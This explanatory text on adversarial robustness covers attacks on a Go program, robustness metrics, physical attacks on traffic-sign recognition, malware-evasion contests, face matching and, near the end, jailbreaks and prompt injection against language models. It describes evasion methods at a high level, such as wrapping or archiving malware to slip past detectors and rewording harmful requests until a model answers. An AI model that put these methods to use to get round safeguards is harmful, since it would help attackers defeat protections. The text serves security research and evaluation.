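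Training on known positions worked against the known attack but not against close variants. One variant, the larger cyclic attack, uses a bigger, more elongated ring, and others differ mainly in the small group of stones inside the ring. People barely notice these differences, and the remedy is always to capture the inner group first, which an amateur can do almost every time. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Search helped more against this attack than against the cyclic ones.

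In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an attacker and training the program to beat it. The program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won over 95% of games against each attacker it trained on, and the final version beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker, trained against that version, still won often. An attacker that had never played the intermediate versions also found a cyclic attack. The training still made the program harder to beat, because this attack mostly failed once the program had 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had quickly extended to high levels of search. The training also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play. With equal search, the final version lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from.

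Finding attacks on a Go program took about 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, if someone can find the attacks with less computation.

The third defence tested whether the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional network, a design that combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it reached roughly the level of top human players. The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against it, and an adapted version won 78%. The adapted attacker's share of computing in the table is high partly because the transformer's training was short. Adapting the attacker took about 409 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics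 processor), compared with 563 for training the transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the flaw comes from self-play, in which a program never meets an opponent that reasons differently.

A 2024 program called ResTNet combines the two designs. It did better than a convolutional network on a set of known cyclic positions but still made mistakes. Because that test used fixed positions, it doesn't show how ResTNet would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

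### Who judged the attacks

| Test | Valid submission | Judge | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird or bicycle | Any image that plainly shows one and not the other | At least three people, unanimously | One confident error |
| Injurious text | Any four sentences, the last of which injures someone | Two people, and a third if they disagree | Time per failure found |
| Go | Any series of legal moves | The rules of the game | Share of games won |

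The choice of judge affected how hard the attackers could search. In Go, a computer can score every game, so the cyclic attacker could train for the equivalent of six years on a single graphics processor. The injury study needed human readers for every text, which limited it to thousands of attacks. Attackers in that study could also win with doubtful cases, because they needed only two votes out of three. The contest's unanimity rule would probably have excluded many of those texts, and contractors would have needed longer to find a failure. Go had a disputable case too, since the passing trick wins only under the computer scoring rules. Human players normally agree to remove hopeless stones before counting.

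### What perturbed inputs would have missed

A perfect warm-up score shows that Qin and Uesato's model resisted three ways of altering given photographs. The open phase could have shown whether the model would confidently mislabel an unaltered photograph, such as one of a heron taken from below.

The round of GPT-3 rewordings in the injury study comes closest to a perturbation test. It could show that the classifier was sensitive to phrasing, but only for injuries a contractor had already thought of. Contractors who wrote examples from scratch found that the classifier missed injuries that a reader has to infer.

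Wang and colleagues describe a test in which Lan and colleagues took existing Go positions and added two moves that barely changed who was winning. KataGo then played badly if its search was limited to fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that a real opponent can't insert moves into a game, and that one who could would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues also relied on KataGo itself, using an 800-visit search, to check that the added moves hadn't changed the balance. The cyclic attack beats KataGo at far more than 800 visits, so this check could have marked the wrong side as winning in a position of that kind.

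## Which robustness numbers are meaningful for which attacker

The tests with attacker-chosen inputs produced a time per failure for the injury classifier and a win rate against KataGo. Neither can be converted into the robust accuracy that most papers on image classifiers report, because each number measures robustness against a different attacker. Which of two classifiers looks safer can also depend on which number the developer uses.

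### What each number estimates

Test error determines both how often honest users see mistakes and how long a test set attack takes on average.

Robust accuracy is an average over random inputs perturbed within a set limit. It suits an attacker with a fixed starting input, provided that the input resembles the test data and the real attacker faces a similar limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that are proven to stay correctly classified under any perturbation within the limit. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, explain that an attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and a proof gives a lower one. If an attack defeats 40 of 100 test images and a verifier proves another 45 safe, the true robust accuracy on those images is between 45% and 60%. Someone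 protecting one known image can skip these averages and attack or certify that image directly.

The minimum perturbation size is the smallest change that makes the model get a particular input wrong. If researchers measure it for every test input, they can plot robust accuracy at every perturbation limit instead of just one. Suppose the minimum sizes for five images are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one model and 2.5 for all five on another. If attackers may make changes of up to 2, the first model withstands attacks on three images and the second on all five. If the limit is 3, the first withstands attacks on two images and the second on none. An attacker who can pick the image needs a change of only 1 against the first model, but 2.5 against the second.

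Such reversals are common. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that moving the perturbation limit away from its standard value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the L∞ ranking. The paper proposes ranking each defence by how far its whole curve falls below the best result that any tested defence achieves at each limit. This avoids an arbitrary choice of limit, but an operator who knows how much attackers can change should still read the curve at that limit.

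The formula for repeated tries gives a reliable success rate for k seeds only if the seeds are independent. If the operator knows the pool of seeds, such as the faces of ten people banned from a building, it's better to attack every member and report the worst case. That result doesn't depend on independence, but it doesn't cover anyone outside the pool.

The time or number of queries before the first failure measures the attacker's effort, which is the useful quantity when an attacker may submit any input and will probably succeed eventually. The result depends on who is attacking and which tools they use. Contractors who attacked the injury classifier found failures much faster with a rewriting tool, and a better tool might have cut the time further.

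| Number | Attacker it informs about | Effect of a weak attack or proof method |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | Submits unmodified random inputs | None |
| Robust accuracy | Must perturb a given random input within a known limit | Too high |
| Certified accuracy | Must perturb a given random input within a known limit | Too low |
| Minimum perturbation size | Must perturb a given input, with no agreed limit | Too large |
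| Success with k seeds | Can try several random inputs and perturb each | Too low |
| Worst case over a pool | Can pick any input from a known set | Misses vulnerable inputs |
| Time or queries to first failure | Can submit anything | Too long |

### Two models that change places

Suppose model A has a test error of 5% and gets 50% of inputs wrong when an attacker perturbs them within some limit. Model B has a test error of 10% but gets only 35% wrong under the same attack. The table shows how often an attacker who needs one error succeeds, assuming inputs are independent.

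| Attacker's inputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One random input, unmodified | 5% | 10% |
| One random input, perturbed | 50% | 35% |
| Ten random inputs, unmodified | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| Ten random inputs, perturbed | 99.9% | 98.7% |

B is clearly better against an attacker who must perturb one given input, while A is better against anyone who submits unmodified inputs. An attacker who has ten starting inputs to perturb nearly always beats both, and B's advantage shrinks from 15 points to just over one.

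Most real systems also serve honest users, who suffer from B's higher test error. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers, each of whom perturbs one given random input. The overall error rates, in percent, are then

A: 5(1 − q) + 50q

B: 10(1 − q) + 35q.

B's error rate is 5 points higher than A's on honest inputs and 15 points lower on attacked ones. If attackers send a fraction q of the inputs, the two models have the same overall error rate when 5(1 − q) = 15q, which gives q = 25%. At q = 10%, A gets 9.5% of all inputs wrong and B gets 12.5% wrong. At q = 40%, A gets 23% wrong and B gets 20% wrong.

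This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that papers on defences state how much weight each kind of error carries, since losing an important email is worse than receiving spam. If an error that an attacker causes does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls from 25% to about 3%.

Letting the attacker choose the starting input has the opposite effect. Suppose each attacker has a copy of the model, tests ten seeds in private and submits one that works, if any does. B is then preferable only if attackers send more than 80% of the inputs. If they send unmodified random inputs instead, A is better whatever share of the inputs they send.

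### The dispute over test error

In their summary, Gilmer and colleagues advise readers choosing between models to assume that raising test error makes a system less secure. They add that a model should be easier to attack if its errors cover more of the space attackers can reach. If the attacker's limits are unknown, better robustness to small perturbations has no clear relationship to security.

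Goodfellow objected to treating the standard test set as representative of real use. He thought the ease of finding, repeating and transferring errors mattered more than their number. He wanted developers to compare models at the rate of attack they expect, because he considered it unrealistic to assume no attacks by looking only at test error, or to assume that every input is an attack by looking only at robust accuracy.

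Goodfellow's method is the more general of the two, because a developer can repeat the calculation for any attacker, including one who makes a test set attack. But the developer has to predict what attackers will do and how often, which is hard, and attackers may strike more often once they find a method that works. The paper's main advice is safer when attackers can choose their inputs freely, because they can then always make a test set attack.

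### The 7.1% threshold

Goodfellow illustrated the method with a plot from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). In logit pairing, the developer trains the network to give an image and its perturbed version the same label and similar logits, which are the scores the network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. On ImageNet, with L∞ changes of up to 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, to 72%.

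The plot shows the overall accuracy of three models as the share of attacked inputs rises. Logit pairing overtakes the undefended model when attackers send 7.1% of the inputs. The third model was trained on a mixture of clean and perturbed images without pairing. It beats logit pairing on clean images and the undefended model on attacked ones, but at every rate of attack one of the other two is more accurate overall.

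The robust accuracy behind the threshold didn't hold up under a longer attack. Kannan and colleagues' attacks had taken at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran a similar attack for up to 1,000 steps on the model Kannan and colleagues had released, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they hadn't released.

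Mosbach and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a second released model, for a smaller version of ImageNet, from 31.8% to 3.6%. Among the models they trained themselves, the best one with logit pairing beat the best one with ordinary adversarial training by 3.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on MNIST, and they couldn't tell whether even those gains were real.

The correction raises the threshold substantially. With Kannan and colleagues' published scores, a threshold of 7.1% would mean that logit pairing reduced clean accuracy by about two points. If the defended model's robust accuracy is really 0.6% and the undefended model's is zero, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 78%.

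### When a stronger attacker seems to do worse

A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so giving an attacker more knowledge or freedom should never make a model look safer. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for published results where the model does look safer. One example is a model that seems to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones, although a white-box attacker could ignore the extra knowledge. Another is a model that seems more accurate when the attacker will accept any wrong label than when the attacker needs a particular one. In both cases, the more powerful attack has probably failed to find errors that exist.

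Mosbach and colleagues trained an MNIST network with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits and takes less compute than the related method of logit pairing. The network's accuracy was 70.6% under PGD, a white-box attack, at the usual settings, and 54.1% under SPSA, a black-box attack. A white-box attacker could also run SPSA, so 70.6% plainly overstated the network's robustness to such an attacker. The 54.1% figure was also far too high, since PGD reduced the accuracy to 5.0% when it used more and larger steps and 10,000 random starting points inside each norm ball. The training had made the loss so uneven that most searches ended on a small local peak.

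An attacker who can choose from a thousand starting images should succeed at least as often as one who is given a single image from that set, because the first attacker can choose the same image. If the attacker with more choice succeeds less often against the same model, either the search for good starting images failed or the two tests used different rules.

Passing this check doesn't prove an evaluation is sound, because every attack in it may be weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a more direct test. The evaluator trains a two-label classifier that is known to have errors inside the norm ball, then runs the attack on it. If the attack can't find those errors, there is little reason to trust a high score on the real task. The evaluator also measures how often random guesses find the errors, to make sure the test isn't too easy.

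Automated tools can look for the same problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) detected 11 of 12 known cases in which a defence hid the gradients that attacks follow, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

### Current benchmark scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also records any lower score that another attack achieves. On the main CIFAR-10 test, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first with 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%, so it ranks second.

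*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaders of the other three tests, ranked by AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse is first in all three, and an adapted attack might lower those scores too. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formulas for repeated tries to the published scores.

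| Test and permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Unmodified images needed for an error, on average | Attacker's success with ten perturbed seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 16 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 22 | 74% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 4 | Over 99.9% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 5 | 99% |

The best available defences therefore give substantial protection when the attacker must use a single given image, but little when the attacker can try ten random images. The ImageNet figures may overstate the danger, because some errors only confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and might not help an attacker.

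Bunzel also compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.50%, so a test set attack on it takes 200 images on average, compared with 16 for the leading robust model. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. Where Bunzel could compare networks of identical design, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test.

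The break-even calculation also applies to these models. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every perturbed image wrong, as undefended networks usually do. The leading robust model is 5.82 points less accurate on clean images but 73.71 points more accurate under attack, so it is the better choice once attackers send about 7% of the inputs. If each attacker can test ten seeds in private and submit one that works, the threshold rises to about 55%.

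These thresholds also apply only if attackers stay within the benchmark's norm. *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench when the evaluation takes the worst case over several norms.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

All these numbers come from tests with at most tens of thousands of inputs, while a popular language model answers many millions of queries. If a developer sees no failures in m random tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/m, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without a failure.

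Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring near misses. A language model can answer the same query in different ways, so even a query that it usually refuses may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and extrapolate from the queries where it is highest:

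1. Estimate p for each of, say, 1,000 random queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to shares too small to appear in the test, such as one query in 100,000.

If we write p as 10^(−x), a straight line in these units means that x shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 typically has p = 0.1% (x = 3) and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 1% (x = 2). Each tenfold increase then multiplies x by two thirds, so the forecast for p is about 4.6% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 13% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

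From the fitted line, the researchers forecast three quantities, which suit different attackers. The worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries, and it matters to someone who can search for the best query and then repeat it. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries with p above some threshold, so it gives the number of random queries an attacker needs to find one that works reliably. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when n queries are each sent once:

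1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one query causes a failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Most of the tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were much further off. A simpler method, which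 fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They also depend on only ten data points, and the test may be too small to show the shape of the extreme tail. In the experiments, the forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far short of the billions a developer might care about.

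Feng and colleagues' method for repeated sampling suits an attacker who has to keep trying the same request, while Jones and colleagues' forecasts cover an attacker who keeps drawing new requests.

Neither method replaces a direct search for failures. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can miss failures if it covers the wrong inputs, and can find failures too rare to come up in practice. The second objection holds for ordinary users and for attackers who draw queries at random, but an attacker who can run a similar search may find those rare failures too.

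## Which attacker real systems face: road signs, email, malware and faces

To pick the right robustness number, an operator first has to work out what attackers want from the system. It helps to ask whether their goal requires one particular input, how many other inputs would work, what any change to the input must preserve, and whether they could get the same result without fooling the model.

### Stop signs that fall over

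An attacker who wants driverless cars to miss one particular stop sign has a fixed starting input, while one who wants to cause a crash anywhere can choose which sign to alter. Either attacker can change the sign's appearance a lot, as long as nobody replaces it before the cars arrive.

Gilmer and colleagues object that either attacker could simply knock the sign over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. Designing a subtle perturbation takes expertise, and the result may not work on the real car, whereas no model can read a fallen sign in any light or from any angle. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down.

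A missing sign is just as dangerous for human drivers. In 1996, three young men died in Florida after driving into a junction whose stop sign was lying at the roadside, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. Prosecutors blamed three people who had stolen other signs, but an appeals court reversed their manslaughter convictions in 2001.

The objection has less force if the car already has a map of the signs. Waymo (2020), which runs driverless taxis, says its stored maps include stop signs and complement what the car's sensors detect. A car with such a map could stop at the right place even if someone had removed the sign. Temporary signs are harder to map. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into motorway construction zones, according to *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). Nobody is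 known to have tampered with those signs, but an attacker who can choose the sign could look for mistakes of this kind. An attacker who has to use a permanent stop sign may also have to defeat the map.

An attacker may want cars to detect a sign that isn't there, for example to make them brake on a motorway. Knocking over real signs wouldn't achieve this, but the attacker could easily use a T-shirt with a road sign printed on it, which shops sell. A human driver would also recognise that sign, so an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion needs an image that only the software classifies as a sign.

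### Hiding signs from commercial cars

Early road tests used academic models. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) compared three starting points for a fake sign: a real traffic sign, a company logo and a blank coloured disc. They printed two examples of each and drove towards them at about 10 mph with a camera behind the windscreen. When their system detected a sign in a frame, it gave the label the attacker wanted 95.74% of the time for the altered traffic signs, 56.60% for the logos and 95.24% for the discs. The low figure for logos may reflect the particular two they used. But the discs show that an attacker who can design the whole image doesn't need to start from a real sign.

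A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general, using four recent cars from best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, and designed each attack on two academic models. One car recognised both signs and the other three recognised one each, which gave 30 combinations of attack, academic model, car and sign, each tried three times.

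The car missed the sign every time in two of the 30 combinations and recognised it every time in the other 28. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested the attacks on other academic models.

Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car. An attacker who only needed some car to miss some sign could use either combination and succeed every time in these tests. But one who had to hide the speed-limit sign from that car, or either sign from the other three cars, would have failed with all six versions of the attack. At a real junction, the attacker doesn't usually choose which cars drive past.

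### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory of signs partly explained the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas an attack that makes a fake sign appear has to work only once.

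Suppose the car has m independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds with probability x at each. The attacker then hides a real sign with probability x^m and makes a fake one appear with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. With x = 50% and m = 5, these probabilities are 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to one published method and estimated success rates of 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for faking one when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. On models the attack wasn't designed for, the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

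However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that both successful attacks fooled has a memory for signs, while the car without one resisted every attack. The chances of fooling a camera at different distances also aren't really independent, since stickers that fool it at 20 metres are likely to fool it at 19.

The test speed may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it is. For safety, the researchers drove at no more than 5 mph, which gave the car more chances to detect the sign. If a sign is visible for 30 metres and the car needs one second to memorise it, the car has about 13 chances at 5 mph but fewer than three at 25 mph. An attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would hide the sign on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 75% at 25 mph.

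Later tests with fake signs had far more success. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or advertisements but are recognised by cars as signs. They drove two production cars past the picture ten times in each set-up. On 97% of the passes, the dashboard showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the generated pictures contained the real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many of the pictures would still look odd on a billboard.

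Ma and colleagues' attacker has no fixed starting input and can place the picture on a billboard, a van or a T-shirt. The 97% isn't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 6.67% because the cars and attack methods differed, but the gap is in the direction the memory formula predicts. The test measured only what the dashboard displayed, but in a separate simulation, a car stopped for the fake stop sign in all ten runs.

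### One email or a million

A fraudster may need to get one particular message, such as a fake supplier invoice, to one accountant. The fraudster can change the wording but has to keep the bank details and the supplier's name. If an email filter blocks the message, sending a dozen versions to the same person may arouse suspicion. The fraudster could also avoid the filter by telephoning the accountant.

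An advertiser can write anything that sells the product and send it to anyone, like the spammer with no preferred message that Barreno and colleagues describe. If a filter lets through 5% of spam, 50,000 of every million advertisements will get through without any attack on the model. The advertiser can then drop the versions that the filter blocks and send more of the others. Some spammers put the whole advertisement in a picture they compose from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues give this as an example of an attack with no starting point.

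### Writing malware or altering a given sample

A malware author can usually use any program that does the intended kind of damage. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would make only small changes to a randomly chosen malicious file, as some research on defences assumes. Malware authors already write viruses that encrypt their contents differently in each copy.

Malware authors still have to avoid many changes that would break their programs. *MAB-Malware* (2020) found that most of the edits made by an older attack tool broke 63.24% of the samples, while a more careful set of edits changed the behaviour of fewer than 4%. An author who has the source code can avoid much of this damage by editing it and rebuilding the program.

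Such constraints don't make a detector robust by themselves. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks on network intrusion detection in which every altered input had to obey the rules of internet traffic. An attacker can't control some features, such as a message's round-trip time. The attacks still caused errors more than 95% of the time. Even when the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, about half of the attacks succeeded.

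### Fifty samples that had to keep working

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, held in 2019, 2020 and 2021, gave entrants fixed starting inputs. Each entrant received the same 50 malicious Windows programs and had to alter them to get past several detectors. An altered program counted only if it behaved like the original when the organisers ran it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

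From 2020, entrants could also submit detectors. According to *Against All Odds* (2020), by that year's winning defenders, a detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds to qualify. Attackers scored a point for each detector that a working sample evaded. The table uses results from Ceschin and Botacin's slides, *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition* (2021). Their team won the attack contest in both years.

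| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 3 | 6 |
| Maximum score | 150 | 300 |
| First place | 150 points, 741 queries | 196 points, 600 queries |
| Second place | 47 points, 162 queries | 167 points, 3,004 queries |
| Third place | 44 points, 150 queries | 114 points, 55,701 queries |

In 2020, Ceschin and Botacin put each sample inside a new program that resembled the Windows calculator. The same wrapper worked for all 50 samples, so having to start from a particular sample hardly limited them. In 2021, the organisers banned wrappers that write the original sample to disk, and nobody got a perfect score. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), the top entrants got between 25 and 32 samples past all six detectors. An attacker with those results would have succeeded if any of the 50 samples would do, but could have failed if they needed a particular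 one.

CUJO AI, one of the organisers, reported that fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions evaded the best detectors. The winning detector was evaded 162 times. The percentage makes the detectors look safer than they were, because one entrant made more than 55,000 of the queries, while the winning attacking team needed only about three queries per point.

### What the malware contests can show

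If a contestant gets a sample past a detector, the detector is also vulnerable to an author who can write new code, because that author could submit the same file. Failure to get a particular sample through proves much less, because the author may still be able to write a different program that does the same damage and evades the detector.

The query counts probably understate the work an outsider would need. In 2020, Ceschin and Botacin had built one of the three detectors, and the organisers had given everyone a copy of another. The top two attackers in 2021 were also the top two defenders. But checking that a sample still worked slowed entrants more than querying the detectors did. Mosquera (2021), who came second, explains in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* that entrants could query the detectors without limit but had to wait an hour between sandbox submissions.

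The sandbox checks sometimes went wrong. In the first weeks of the 2019 contest, they rejected working samples and accepted broken ones, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*. For the last five days of the 2020 contest, they accepted every sample, even ones that crashed. The organisers noticed only after they had picked a winner, and the correction changed the result, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). About 60 people registered that year, but only five got a working sample past any detector, so the results depend heavily on a few people's skill.

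The same account shows that an attacker may need to know little about machine learning. The organisers scanned ten of the original samples with VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs on a file, and on average 79% of the programs detected them. The figure was 62% for the winning team's versions, and 53% when the organisers packed the originals into self-extracting archives with WinRAR, a common compression program. WinRAR was therefore better than the winning attack at getting malware past a scan of the file alone. However, the test covered only ten samples, and antivirus programs on a user's computer may catch the malware once the archive opens.

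### Faces at a door and on a phone

A person banned from a building has to stop the cameras from matching their face to a photograph on a list. They must use their own face, but they may change it a great deal. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the undisguised face isn't a starting input in the usual sense, because the guards never see it and can't compare it with the disguise. The disguise only has to look like a real person. If any member of a banned group will do, the group can also send whoever is easiest to disguise. One person with a poor disguise can't send someone else, though they might find an entrance without a camera.

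A thief with a stolen phone needs the opposite error, a false match. The thief has to match one particular owner but can present any face, mask or model that the sensors will accept. As in some attacks on hash functions, the target is fixed, here the owner's stored face, and the attacker searches for an input that matches it. The thief may find it easier to watch the owner type the passcode before taking the phone.

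Impostors have more freedom at a door that opens for anyone on a list, because they can match any person on it. Suppose the system wrongly matches two random faces once in 10,000 comparisons, and that comparisons are independent. One impostor has a 0.01% chance of matching a particular employee, but about a 5% chance of matching at least one of 500. If ten impostors each try, there are 5,000 comparisons, and the chance of at least one match rises to 39%. Face matching resembles a hash collision more than ordinary classification does, because the number of possible pairs is the number of impostors multiplied by the number of employees.

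A thief with many stolen phones could look for a single face that matches as many owners as possible. Researchers have built artificial faces and fingerprints for this purpose, called master faces and master prints. If an ordinary face matches one owner in 10,000, a thief who tries it on 100 phones has about a 1% chance of opening at least one. A master face that matched one owner in 100 would raise that chance to about 63%, but its chance of opening one particular phone would still be only 1%.

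### Uploads and number plates that can't be swapped

Some attackers have only one input, such as a pirate re-posting a particular boxing match. But the pirate's viewers want the attack to succeed and will put up with obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates crop the picture, film a television screen or hide a film inside a 360-degree video. Pirates can also move to a website that has no copyright filter.

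A harasser who posts an intimate picture of a particular person has a similar constraint, since the person must remain recognisable. A harasser with several such pictures can choose among them, but still has far fewer options than a troll who just wants to post something offensive. The people who see the picture haven't agreed to help, so some may report it. The harasser may also send it directly to people the victim knows, which no filter on a public site would catch.

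Drivers who want to avoid speeding fines have to start with their own number plate. A subtle perturbation might make the camera misread it, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person may then review the photograph and read the plate correctly. Mud or a retractable cover would work better because it would also stop the reviewer from reading the plate.

### The pattern across the cases

| Attacker | Input that the goal names | Substitutes | What must survive | Way around the model |
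|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a crash at one junction | One sign | None | Almost nothing | Knock the sign over |
| Wants a crash anywhere | None | Any sign | Almost nothing | Knock a sign over |
| Fraudster | One message | Rewordings | Bank details and supplier's name | Telephone |
| Advertiser | None | Any advertisement | The offer | Advertise elsewhere |
| Malware author | None | Any program that does the damage | The damage | Trick someone into giving access |
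| Contest entrant | Each of 50 programs | None | The program's behaviour | Barred by the rules |
| One banned person | Their own face | Disguises | The look of a real person | Unwatched entrance |
| Banned group | None | Any member, in any disguise | The look of a real person | Unwatched entrance |
| Phone thief | None, but one owner | Any face or object | Nothing | Learn the passcode |
| Video pirate | One video | None | A watchable picture | Another website |
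| Harasser | Pictures of one person | A few others | A recognisable person | Send it directly |

Even attackers who have to use a particular input can usually change it visibly. None of them has to stay within a small norm ball, so high robust accuracy on a standard benchmark wouldn't show that any of these systems is safe.

A fixed input also lets the defender prepare. Defenders can record the stop sign on a map, the broadcaster can supply a copy of the match, and the building's security staff already have a photograph of the banned person. Defenders can't prepare this way for an advertisement or a virus that nobody has written yet.

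## Language models: a given request or any request

People who misuse a language model write the input themselves, so they usually don't have to start from a given text, but their goal may be fixed. Someone who needs the answer to a particular harmful question can ask it in any wording, length or language, as long as the answer is still useful. Like the spammer who must deliver an advertisement, this attacker faces a content constraint, but on the model's output rather than its input.

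Someone who wants to embarrass a developer can use a screenshot of any shocking reply. A person attempting something complicated, such as making a weapon, has a harder task because they need answers to a series of questions. In prompt injection, someone else sets the model's task, and the attacker controls only part of the text the model reads.

| Attacker | What is fixed | What the attacker chooses | What counts as success |
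|---|---|---|---|
| Misuser with one question | The question | The wording | One useful answer |
| Misuser with a project | A series of questions | The wording | Useful answers to nearly all of them |
| Someone out to embarrass the developer | Nothing | Everything | One bad reply |
| Prompt injector | The user's task and most of the text | One web page, email or document | One action the user didn't ask for |

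### Scoring a list one request at a time

Many evaluations use a fixed list of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (2024) attempted to standardise these evaluations, and its first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. An attack method turns each request on the list into a prompt, and a judge decides whether the model's reply fulfils the request. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), HarmBench's judge is a language model trained to approximate human decisions. The result is an attack success rate, the share of listed requests for which the attack worked.

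This rate is the counterpart of robust accuracy. It estimates the chance of success for a misuser whose question resembles a random one from the list, but it is little help in predicting whether an attacker can get a harmful answer to at least one question. Suppose a model answers 2% of 200 harmful requests when an evaluator tries each of them once. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can run through the list and has at least a 98% chance of getting one. The chance is only 2% on the first try for someone with one given question, and more tries won't help if the model always refuses that question.

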